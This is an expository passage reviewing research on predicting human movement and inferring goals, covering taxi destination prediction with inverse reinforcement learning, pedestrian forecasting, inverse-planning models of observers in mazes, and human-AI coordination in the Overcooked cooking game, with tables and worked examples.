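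P(destination | drive from A to B) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination)

Each Z term is the combined weight of all paths to that destination, one starting from B and the other from A. The ratio is high if the drive has brought the taxi much closer to the destination and low if the taxi would have to turn back. P(destination) is the prior, which the researchers based on where earlier trips had ended.

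Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the role of the prior with five possible destinations around the city. A taxi heading west is unlikely to be going to any of the three in the east. Its route so far gives little evidence for one of the two western destinations over the other, so the model divides its probability between them mainly according to how popular each was previously.

The companion paper set a harder task, with no short list of destinations to choose from. For each of 1,881 trips, each model predicted a single point, and the researchers measured its distance from where the trip ended. One rival model was the researchers' own version of Predestination, which Krumm and Horvitz had designed on the principle that a driver's route so far is usually an efficient way to the destination.

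| Average error in kilometres after seeing this much of the trip | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn counts, 20 by 20 grid | 9.69 | 8.99 | 8.23 | 7.66 | 6.94 | 6.40 |
| Predestination, 80 by 80 grid, average of its guesses | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Maximum entropy, most probable destination | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Maximum entropy, average of its guesses | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

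After 90% of a trip, the best prediction was still more than 3 kilometres off. Early in the trip, the most probable destination was a less accurate prediction than the average of all the candidates, which suggests that the model could barely predict where the taxi was going. Averaging reduces the risk of a large error by choosing a point between the candidates, though that point may be somewhere nobody wants to go.

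Models predicted a taxi driver's next turn well when given the driver's destination, but had difficulty inferring the destination from the turns. This reverses the usual contrast, in which models capture goals but miss individual actions. Taxi drivers' destinations are hard to infer because passengers choose them. Ziebart and colleagues expect ordinary drivers to have more predictable destinations, because they visit fewer places, but less predictable routes, because they choose less efficient ones.

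Predestination's results also bear on the second claim. It assumes that drivers travel efficiently but doesn't learn what kinds of road they prefer. For most of the second half of the trip, it predicted the destination about as well as the maximum entropy model, which had learned those preferences. At the start of the trip, the maximum entropy model's predictions were 2 kilometres closer. Its learned preferences and extra traffic information may have helped, but the two systems also differed in how finely they represented the map.

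### Pedestrians over the next five seconds

Unlike taxi drivers, pedestrians don't have to follow roads. Robots and self-driving cars mostly need to know where a pedestrian will be in the next few seconds. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested how well one can predict this by assuming that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. To predict each new position, it repeats the change between the person's last two.

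The tests used recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university grounds and shopping streets. Each model received up to 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The learned models trained on four places and made predictions for the fifth.

| Model | Average error over the 4.8 seconds | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
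| RED, a recurrent neural network | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM, a network that also uses other pedestrians' movements | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression on the past path | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.74 m | 1.48 m |
| Constant acceleration | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |
| Standard recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.99 m | 2.08 m |

Someone walking at 1.3 metres a second covers about 6 metres in this time, so an error of 0.83 metres is quite small. The rule also uses no information about where the person wants to go.

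Constant velocity's lead over RED, a neural network, comes from only one of the five places, the street outside a hotel, where its final error was 0.51 metres and RED's was 0.94. In the other four places the two were practically equal, with average final errors of 0.91 and 0.90 metres.

Most people in the hotel scene walked up or down the picture, while in the other recordings most walked across it. Schöller and colleagues argue that the networks had learned the usual directions of travel and wrongly applied them to the new place. In the hotel scene, the simple feed-forward network's final error was 3.12 metres, more than six times that of the constant-velocity model, and the standard recurrent network's was 6.07 metres. A prior about where people go can therefore make predictions worse than having no prior, if it was learned somewhere else.

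Some networks predict several possible paths, and researchers at the time often scored only the closest of 20 guesses. Schöller and colleagues gave the constant-velocity model the same advantage by adding random changes of direction. Its average final error fell to 0.56 metres, compared with 0.60 for Social GAN, one of these networks. Low errors of this kind are much less useful to a robot, which has no way to identify the closest guess in advance.

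The learned models compared with constant velocity had no explicit goals or planners, so these results don't test it against an agent model. They do show that knowing a person's goal has little room to improve a forecast over 4.8 seconds, because the person's current speed and direction already predict most of the path. The remaining errors tend to come from events like sudden sharp turns, which the researchers consider impossible to foresee from past movement alone.

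*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) still uses the rule in its planner for robots that move among people. The planner predicts that anyone walking in a straight line will continue at constant velocity, and that anyone walking in a circle will continue around it.

### Where constant velocity runs out

A small error in predicted direction causes a larger error in predicted position the farther someone walks. If their path differs by 10 degrees from the predicted line, the forecast is off by about 1 metre after 6 metres of walking and about 10 metres after 60. The predicted line may also pass through a wall. A model that includes the locations of doors can avoid both errors, because people who take different paths to the same door end up in the same place.

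The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) sorts forecasting methods by their assumptions about what causes movement. Physics-based methods, such as constant velocity, extend the person's current motion. Pattern-based methods learn typical paths from other people's movements. Planning-based methods assume the person has a destination, then consider possible ways of reaching it, an approach the survey connects with long-term motion. Another survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), still lists methods that treat people as maximising a reward separately from physics-based methods and deep learning.

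Constant velocity can be a poor predictor of where a walk will end. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) groups similar paths and finds the points where people switch from one typical stretch to another. The model's predictions included the true end point 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. This measure favours a model that can name several possible end points over one that follows a single line. The model also learns typical paths, so its success isn't evidence that a reward function is needed, and knowing where people usually go may be enough.

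An agent model has an advantage when the surroundings change, as when Ana's café moved. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied maximum entropy IRL to people walking indoors, using features of the surroundings instead of road features. If someone moves a table, the planner recalculates and predicts paths around its new position. The researchers wanted robots to use these forecasts to reach their destinations quickly without getting in people's way.

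But a planner without momentum doesn't account for which way a person is facing, only for where they are and where they might be going. Ratliff and colleagues trained a goal model on 20 paths that a laser tracker recorded in an office, and tested it on 20 more. When they added the angles between successive steps, so that the model could give smooth paths more probability than sudden turns, it gave the actual paths more probability. The information that makes constant velocity work over a few seconds is therefore useful to an agent model too.

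Some more recent neural networks combine the two ideas without assuming a full planner. *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021) points out that errors accumulate when a model predicts a path one step at a time, and it adds a separate process that estimates the walker's goal to limit errors later in the path.

### When the walker doesn't follow the plan

A robot with a goal model can be confidently wrong. If it expects someone to walk to the door and that person swerves around a wet patch of floor that the robot's sensors missed, the model will go on predicting a return to the direct path. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) let the robot treat such departures as evidence about its own model. They use the Boltzmann rule but don't fix β beforehand. The robot updates the probability of each value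 of β as it watches:

P(β | actions) ∝ P(β) × ∏ P(action | state, β)

For example, a delivery robot might expect Ana to walk to the café north-east of her. It considers two values of β. If β is 1.1, she goes north or east with probability 0.45 each and south or west with probability 0.05 each. If β is 0, each direction has probability 0.25. The robot starts out 90% confident that β is 1.1, so it predicts north with probability 0.43 and south with probability 0.07.

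Ana now walks two blocks south, which had a probability of 0.0025 at the higher β and 0.0625 at β = 0. The robot's confidence in the higher β drops from 90% to 26%, and it now predicts that she will walk the next block north with probability 0.30 and south with probability 0.20. It should now keep some distance from her on every side. As soon as she starts walking towards the café again, its confidence recovers and it can pass more closely.

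Here a low β means that the robot's goal model predicts Ana's current actions poorly, and the robot doesn't have to identify the cause. Fisac and colleagues tried the method with a quadcopter flying around a walking person. They combined it with limits on how far the quadcopter could stray from its planned path, which let them calculate a bound on the collision risk.

Lowering β makes the forecast vaguer. If the observer's list of possible destinations had included the library, the observer would have concluded from the same two steps that Ana was almost certainly going there, and would have predicted south or east next. Lowering β is useful when the real explanation isn't on the list.

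### Commuters who learn from yesterday's traffic

The taxi model gives drivers one fixed set of preferences, but people who make the same journey every day learn from it. A commuter who got stuck on the bridge on Monday may take the tunnel on Tuesday, while another sticks with the bridge out of habit. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists several such tendencies from earlier research, including inertia, indifference to small differences in travel time, and a liking or dislike for risk. A planner that picks the route with the best expected reward could mispredict people with any of these tendencies.

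Liu and colleagues model each traveller with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. The model is given a record of the routes it has taken and how long they took, and a written persona that describes how the traveller makes decisions. Earlier researchers wrote the persona in advance, for example from the five main personality traits in psychology, or learned it as ratings on a fixed list of factors. Liu and colleagues instead have a second language model compare the simulated choices with a real person's and rewrite the persona to reduce the differences. This rewriting plays much the same role as updating θ in the taxi model, but it changes sentences instead of weights.

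Liu and colleagues tested the system on data from an experiment in which people chose a route day after day. It matched individual travellers better than existing methods based on language models and gave more accurate totals for the traffic on each route. They report that it tracked both people's decisions and changes over time in how they made them.

The studies that Liu and colleagues review found that, without further fitting, language models' choices reflected different preferences and decision rules from those of human travellers, and changed less when the situation changed. The models' general knowledge of travel was enough to produce plausible travellers, but the researchers needed data on people's actual choices to make them resemble the travellers in the experiment.

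## Figures in a maze: how observers and programs infer a goal

Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model predicted destinations anywhere in a city, and late in a trip it was still off by kilometres. Psychologists who study how people infer one another's goals usually set a much simpler problem, with only a few possible destinations. They show observers a figure crossing a maze towards one of a few marked places, ask where it is going, and check whether a model based on inverse planning gives the same answers. The models match the observers' answers very well, although the figures are mostly shapes on a screen whose paths the researchers designed.

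### Aliens, a wall and three letters

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people short animations of a circle moving across a 17-by-9 grid. They told them that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three squares, marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the others were relative to it.

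The researchers then calculated the same judgements with a planner that follows the Boltzmann rule and pays for every step. They tried four versions of the model, which differ in what a goal can be:

- With a fixed goal, the alien heads for one place throughout and any detour is noise.
- With changing goals, it may switch to another goal after any move.
- With subgoals, it may visit some other square on the way.
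- With the latest-move rule, only the most recent move counts as evidence.

The gap in the wall makes it possible to tell these versions apart. The shorter route to B, in the lower right corner, led through the gap, but in one animation the alien went around the top of the wall. Participants then rated A, in the upper right corner, nearly twice as likely as B to be the goal, although the alien's latest moves fitted both equally well. One step later it turned towards B, and participants immediately switched to B. The fixed-goal model still rated A more likely because of the earlier moves. The latest-move rule predicted the switch but not the earlier preference for A. The changing-goals model matched participants' ratings at both points.

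In a second experiment, 16 people saw whole paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal up to four times, sometimes by a detour, and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's average answers. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

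| What the model allows | Current goal | Earlier goal, judged afterwards | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No version did best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues also worked out, without using people's answers, which kind of goal best explained the aliens' paths in each experiment. It was always the kind that people seemed to use. The latest-move rule came close in the first two experiments because most paths pointed clearly at one place.

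A subgoal can explain any detour, so a model that allows subgoals could infer them everywhere if its prior did not make each one unlikely. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the alien has a subgoal or has none, and the subgoal could be any of 100 squares. Each particular square then starts out 100 times less likely than no subgoal. If a detour through that square is ten times as probable with the subgoal as without it, one trip still leaves the odds at 10 to 1 against the subgoal. After three trips they are 10 to 1 in favour. Participants likewise became surer of a subgoal as they watched more detours through the same square.

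### The truck that wasn't there

The maze models assume that the alien can see everything. A similar assumption failed in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the traveller whose café had closed. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped the maze models' assumption and inferred beliefs and desires together.

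In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots. From his door he can see only the Korean truck, in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears on screen.

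The model starts with a grid of possible desires and initial beliefs, all about equally probable. For each combination, it calculates what the student would see at each point, how his beliefs would change and where he would walk next. It then raises the probability of the combinations that make the observed walk likely. Across 73 scenarios, its answers correlated with those of 16 participants at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are correlated at 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. A version with no penalty for walking correlated at 0.75 and 0.10.

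A rule that used only the direction of the student's movements, and no mental states, did practically as well on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). Its ten weights came from participants' answers. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for lunch and inferred where three hidden food carts stood. The rule needed 48 new weights and reached only 0.61, while the inverse planning model reached 0.91.

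The model matched people's desire ratings mainly at the level of broad scenario types. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, such as "looks behind the building and comes back". Once Baker and colleagues accounted for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios were almost unrelated to people's desire ratings (0.07), though the ratings varied little within a type.

### Why a poor forecast of the next step can be good enough

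These correlations concern goals, beliefs and whole routes. A model can do well on them and still predict single moves badly, because to infer a goal it only has to compare goals with one another. With two candidates, g₁ and g₂, each observed action a in state s multiplies the odds between them by

P(a | s, g₁) / P(a | s, g₂)

If the model misjudges both probabilities by the same factor, the error cancels.

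Suppose Ana stops at one corner in five to look at her phone, whether she is going to the café or the library. A model that gives such a stop a probability of 0.01 for either destination greatly underestimates how often she stops, so it gets a poor log score. But the likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so the stop correctly leaves the odds between the two destinations unchanged.

The model can also be much too vague about direction. When β was about 1.1, Ana was nine times as likely to take a given useful direction as a useless one. At β = 0.5 she would be only 2.7 times as likely, and if she wanted the café, the model would assign north and east a probability of 0.37 each. Yet every block north would multiply the odds for the café by 2.7. After five blocks the odds would be about 148 to 1, a probability of 99.3%.

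Errors that favour one goal over another don't cancel. If roadworks that the observer hasn't noticed send Ana two blocks south on her way to the café, the model with the higher β will favour the library by 81 to 1. Small errors of this kind also multiply, so a model that overstates the ratio by half at every step is off by a factor of 58 after ten steps. Someone with a bad plan can cause such errors by walking a long way in the wrong direction.

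### Plan a little, act, plan again

In a Boltzmann model, the agent knows the best route from every position and errs only at individual steps. But someone who walks to a locked door before remembering the key has made one planning mistake rather than a separate error at each step. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) therefore modeled errors in the planning itself in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

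Their simulated agent draws a random budget, which limits how many states it can explore, and searches for a way to its goal g. For each state s within reach, it adds the cost c(s) of getting there to a rough estimate h(s,g) of the cost that remains. It then picks the next state to explore at random, favouring low totals:

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s,g)) / τ)

A higher τ makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out its partial plan, then searches again from where it ends up. If h measures distance and ignores locked doors, the agent may well set off without a key.

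Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) to infer the goal of such an agent. It uses a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses and reweights them as evidence arrives. Each guess, or particle, is a goal and a plan.

1. Draw the goals from the prior, and give every particle the same weight and an empty plan.
2. When a new observation arrives, move each particle forward one step. If its plan already covers that step, follow the plan. If the plan has run out or didn't foresee the present state, run the limited search to extend it.
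3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if that particle were right.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, redraw the set so that poor guesses drop out. Then try altering the remaining ones, either with a goal near the agent's present position or with a new plan from about the point where the old one departed from the observed path.
5. Add up the weights of all particles that share a goal to get that goal's probability.

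The observer never has to solve the whole problem for every possible goal. One test used a maze with three gems behind locked doors. Each key works only once, and a careless agent can lock itself out permanently. SIPS needed 3.3 seconds of computing before the first observation, compared with 55 minutes for an ordinary Boltzmann model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal on ten paths through this maze, six of which involved poor or failed plans. SIPS's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, and a Boltzmann model's at 0.51. On one path, the agent fetched a key, set off and then turned back for a second key needed only for the blue gem. Both the people and SIPS then inferred that the goal was the blue gem. The Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because it treats turning back as a normal way to correct a random slip.

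The researchers also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first on efficient and inefficient simulated paths. The "helped" Boltzmann model in the table had access to all the paths in advance, so it could focus its calculations on the relevant states.

| Task and number of candidate goals | Share of path seen | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a passenger, 3 | 25% | 53% | 33% | 42% |
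| | 75% | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 | 25% | 74% | 33% | 44% |
| | 75% | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Lettered blocks, 5 | 25% | 78% | 42% | 73% |
| | 75% | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 | 25% | 65% | 5% | 94% |
| | 75% | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann model did badly on the larger tasks mainly because its calculations never converged. With help, it beat SIPS on all four tasks by the 75% mark, though it gave the true goal a lower probability in every task except the taxi one. In the gem maze, that probability averaged 0.42 at the 75% mark, compared with 0.61 for SIPS. The inefficient simulated agents also planned exactly as SIPS assumes, which made the test easier for SIPS.

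A small test on real people avoided this problem. Five people produced paths in the gem maze and in the block game, where the aim is to spell one of five words. At the 75% mark, SIPS ranked the person's true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in the block game. Random guesses would have been right 33% and 20% of the time.

### Locked gems and a misspelt pear

People also press the wrong button or misremember what they were trying to do. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the replanning agent. At each step, the agent may carry out an action it didn't intend or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

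In one gem maze, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors between it and the red gem, then got stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, people recognised that the agent wanted the red gem, even though it could no longer get there. The new model made the same inference, but the Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. In the block game, an agent that was trying to spell "pear" stacked "paer". People and the new model treated this as a misspelling of "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which was fewer moves away.

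Over 16 paths in each game, the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 for the gems (18 people) and 0.86 for the blocks (27 people), higher than for any version that left out a kind of mistake. But simpler models were sometimes just as good. Those that allowed only for slips did slightly better on slips in the gem maze, and the Boltzmann model did well in the block game even on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo them. A realistic planner therefore seems to matter most when a mistake lasts for many steps.

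Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants to describe any mistakes they noticed. In the block game, participants spotted 70% of the mistakes but correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time. They could often tell what the agent's goal was without knowing why it had made a particular move.

### What the observers knew beforehand

All of these models have the map and the effects of every move built in before the first observation. They also assume that the actor wants to reach its goal efficiently and plans reasonably well. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues excluded five of 78 possible scenarios from the analysis because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit that of a rational agent.

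The list of goals may be the most helpful thing the researchers supplied. Only three of the first maze's 153 squares carried a letter. An alien walking towards A is also walking towards every square on the way, and if any of those squares could be its goal, an observer would have to wait to see where it stopped. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treated all the goals on their lists as equally likely, so their prior didn't favour the right one. In the server task, the observed actions raised SIPS's success rate from the 5% expected by chance to 87%. The actions were therefore highly informative, but only about which of the 20 listed goals was right. Alanqary and colleagues say they leave aside how people come up with candidate goals.

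A high correlation with human judgement is also weak evidence that the inferred goal is true. If Ana walks two blocks north to post a letter before going to the library, the model and a hundred observers may all agree that she wants coffee. The maze experiments had no real person whose goal could be checked against the inference. The researchers fitted β to the observers' answers, so it measures how reliable people expect an alien to be. It was lower in the second experiment, and Baker and colleagues suggest this was partly because the instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go.

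They also point out that people's ideas about how others act may be simpler than how others really act, much as everyday ideas about motion are simpler than physics. The 2017 study similarly suggests that people may plan efficiently when they walk to lunch, and that observers may then wrongly expect the same efficiency elsewhere. That would explain why experiments showing irrational choices seem so surprising. If so, an inverse planning model could describe observers accurately but actors poorly. SIPS's results on five people are the only ones here that compare an inferred goal with a real person's goal.

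### Asking a language model for the hypotheses

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that receives a story and a question about what a character wants, believes or will do. A language model extracts the events, chooses which mental variables to include and proposes a few possible values for each. It also estimates probabilities, such as how likely a person with a certain goal and belief is to act as the character did. The program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

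The program then decides whether its model of the character is good enough by calculating a score:

U = −H − C

H is the entropy of the answer, so a less certain answer scores lower. C is a small penalty for each mental variable. If U is too low, the program adds a variable or includes an earlier event.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The program must judge whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes what she may have seen and believed but not what she did. This model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so H is 0.693. With a penalty of 0.04, U is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. The program therefore adds her goal and her action to the model. These help because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses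 she knew were damaged.

On five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9%. GPT-4o, the language model it used, scored 63.4% when answering directly. When the researchers specified the variables themselves, the program reached 82.7%, so automating that choice lowered the score by less than two percentage points. These tests have correct answers, but the characters are fictional, and the people or programs that wrote the stories decided what the characters think.

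AutoToM removes the need to write a new list for every situation, but it still depends on prior assumptions. It considers only the goals that its language model generates, which are those the model rates as plausible. If the true goal is not among them, no amount of evidence can make it probable. The language model's estimates of how people act also replace the planner. Zhang and colleagues still chose the available variables (goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds), which they took from earlier models of decision-making. They report that the program sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or omits a relevant variable.

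The score U can't detect a bad assumption, because a model scores better when it is more certain, whether or not its answer is right. A model that is 99% sure of the wrong answer to a two-way question has an entropy of 0.06, while one that is 80% sure of the right answer has an entropy of 0.50. If both had the same number of variables, the program would choose the model with the wrong answer.

A hand-written prior is at least easy to inspect, since anyone can read a list of three gems and see what is missing. AutoToM shows the hypotheses and probabilities it used for each question, but not why the language model generated those hypotheses and no others. Its estimates of how people act also need checking against real behaviour, as the route-choice studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed showed.

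## A cooking game and household routines: goal models against imitation and scripts

In the maze studies, an observer only had to work out where a figure was going. Each of two people cooking together in a small kitchen must also predict where the other will step in the next second or so, and act on that prediction immediately. Researchers have studied this problem with a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players make soup as a team. Both want to deliver as many soups as possible, so a modeller knows the reward function beforehand, as in chess.

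### Planning for a partner who never errs

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game to find out what kind of program makes a good partner for a person. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup they deliver earns 20 points. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of them. The game has five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and another where neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help.

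Many game-playing programs, like the chess engine Leela, learn by self-play. Such a program in effect chooses moves as if the other player would do what it would do. This works very well against people in competitive games like Go, and Carroll and colleagues explain why with a small example. Against an opponent, the program picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against perfect play, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. With a partner, it picks the move that would bring 8 points if both played perfectly, but they get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

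Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained an imitation model on half of them. To account for how people play, they trained a program to score as many points as possible with this model as its partner. A second imitation model, trained on the other half of the games, stood in for a person in simulated tests.

The self-play programs scored extremely well with their own copies and far worse with the stand-in. A planner that recomputed the best joint plan for both cooks after every step showed the same drop, largely because it assumed efficient movement and people are much slower. These programs assumed the right goal for their partner but still greatly overestimated how many soups the team would deliver. Under the first claim, agent models should do well on outcomes like this one, but a team's score depends on whether the two players'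 steps fit together. The program trained with the imitation model came closer to the best achievable score.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three programs. One was trained through self-play, one in a small population of varied programs, and one with the imitation model. The program trained with the imitation model earned the highest scores in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two programs in the remaining kitchens. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. The overall difference between the programs was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games, many of them because the person ignored the cooking and got in the program's way to see how it would react. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

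Carroll and colleagues also used each program to predict people's actions in these games. The imitation models did reasonably well, but the self-play programs did poorly. In one kitchen, the self-play program used only the upper pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the lower one. In another, where the cooks walk around a central counter, it usually acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and it kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Similarly, Ana had 252 equally short routes to the café, and a program that had learned one of them by self-play would have failed to predict her taking any of the other 251.

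The imitation partner may have helped for a reason other than its resemblance to people. It behaved more randomly than a self-play program, so training with it exposed the new program to more situations. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because training in a population should have had the same benefit and didn't. But their population had only three members, which isn't much variety.

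The imitation models also didn't capture everything people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares how players divided the work in three of the kitchens, such as what share of the soups each delivered. People divided it in ways that never appeared in the imitation models' games. A test against a simulated partner can therefore miss problems that a human partner would cause.

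### Cooks who repeat their mistakes

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) used Carroll and colleagues' recordings to test how well a Boltzmann model predicts people's next actions. The model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens they tried, even though it had the correct reward function.

They blame the model's assumption that each mistake is random and independent of the others. Under that assumption, an observer who knows the reward learns nothing about a person's next action from their earlier ones. But people are more consistent than this, so someone who walks round the counter the long way will probably do it again, out of habit or because they never noticed the shorter way.

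Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the Boltzmann rule once, to the person's whole policy:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its average total reward. The formula gives the observer's prior over policies. After each action, the observer updates the probability of every policy by Bayes' rule, then predicts the next action by averaging over the policies.

Suppose Ana can reach the café by the street or, a little more slowly, through the park. For simplicity, she has only two possible policies, one that takes the street 95% of the time and one that takes the park 95% of the time. The street policy earns more reward, so it starts out, say, nine times as probable. The forecast for the park on Monday is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14%. If Ana takes the park, the forecast for Tuesday rises to 66%, and after four days in the park it reaches 95%. A Boltzmann model that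 started at 14% would still predict 14% on Friday.

Ana may like the park, in which case her detour isn't a mistake. Whether she does makes no difference to the forecast for Friday, but it matters for the goal, because Laidlaw and Dragan's model holds the reward fixed and attributes every consistent departure to the policy.

A real kitchen allows infinitely many policies. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a neural network that turns a random list of 1,000 numbers into a policy, and adjusted it until it produced policies that were both high-scoring and varied, favouring those that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. They then drew 50,000 policies, ran each one for a game with no human players, and trained a second network on those games to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far.

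The resulting model predicted real people nearly as well as an imitation model trained on human games in the same kitchen. It used only the reward, the assumption of consistency and the earlier part of the roughly three-minute game it was predicting. So the standard model failed to predict next actions because of its planner, and a better planner with the same goal removed most of that failure.

People in the recordings did nothing most of the time, so a model could score well just by predicting that they would stay put. Laidlaw and Dragan checked this by leaving out all such moments. The Boltzmann model then did better than before, but still worse than the imitation model and the new model. The new model predicted the right action slightly less often than the imitation model, though its log score was similar. A version of the new model with no reward, which started from random policies,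 had seemed to rival the others, but it predicted "stay" nearly all the time and did badly on everything else, so knowing the goal did help to predict single actions.

A Boltzmann model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can still help infer the correct reward, because errors that affect every candidate goal equally cancel out, as they did with Ana's phone stops. Laidlaw and Dragan also argue that such a model can't be used this way, which goes too far. But repeated mistakes often don't cancel. Four walks through the park look like four independent pieces of evidence for a goal there, when they may all come from one habit.

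### A lane change that nobody has recorded

An imitation model needs examples of the behaviour it has to predict. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study of human-robot interaction, examined what happens when those examples are missing. In the study, a robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with two trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes and another car coming up from behind. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of that car, but this works only if the driver makes room.

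The human drivers in the study were all simulated, so the researchers could control how far they departed from the robot's assumptions. One version of the robot used a goal model in which the driver wants to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions, and it used IRL to learn how much weight the driver gives each goal. Another version used a neural network that predicted the driver's next movements from the driver's recent movements and the robot's plan, without representing any goal. Both models started with recordings of the driver alone on the road.

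The robot with the goal model merged in front of the driver from the start. It had no examples of drivers making room, but its planner could calculate that a driver who wants to avoid a collision will slow down. The robot with the network let the other car pass. Recordings of drivers near a robot that kept a constant speed improved the goal model but not the network. Letting the robot with the network gather its own experience didn't help either, because it never tried to merge and so collected no data on how drivers react. The network caught up only after the researchers added examples of well-executed merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

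In this comparison, the simulated driver planned exactly as the goal model assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, and another braked in panic whenever a car came close behind. The goal model still did better at first. With more data, the network matched it in most cases but never surpassed it.

But the goal model did not always win by predicting better. It wrongly predicted that the most aggressive simulated driver, who tried to stay ahead of the robot, would slow down a lot, so the robot merged. This error happened to help because the robot could plan only a short way ahead. With a correct prediction, it would have held back and earned less in the long run. Swamy and colleagues expect that with enough suitable data a network would usually do better than a goal model. The merging result is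 also a reason for caution about the Overcooked scores, since a partner that earns more points does not necessarily predict people more accurately.

Before the first encounter, the goal model's whole advantage came from assuming that drivers avoid crashes. This assumption is an example of the common-sense priors in the second claim, and no amount of the wrong data could replace it here.

### Behaviour written as a program

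Someone who steps onto a pedestrian crossing will almost certainly walk to the other side. A driver can predict this without knowing where the person is going or what they believe, because people follow a script at crossings. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that much everyday behaviour is scripted in this way, and that a short computer program describes it better than a goal and a planner do.

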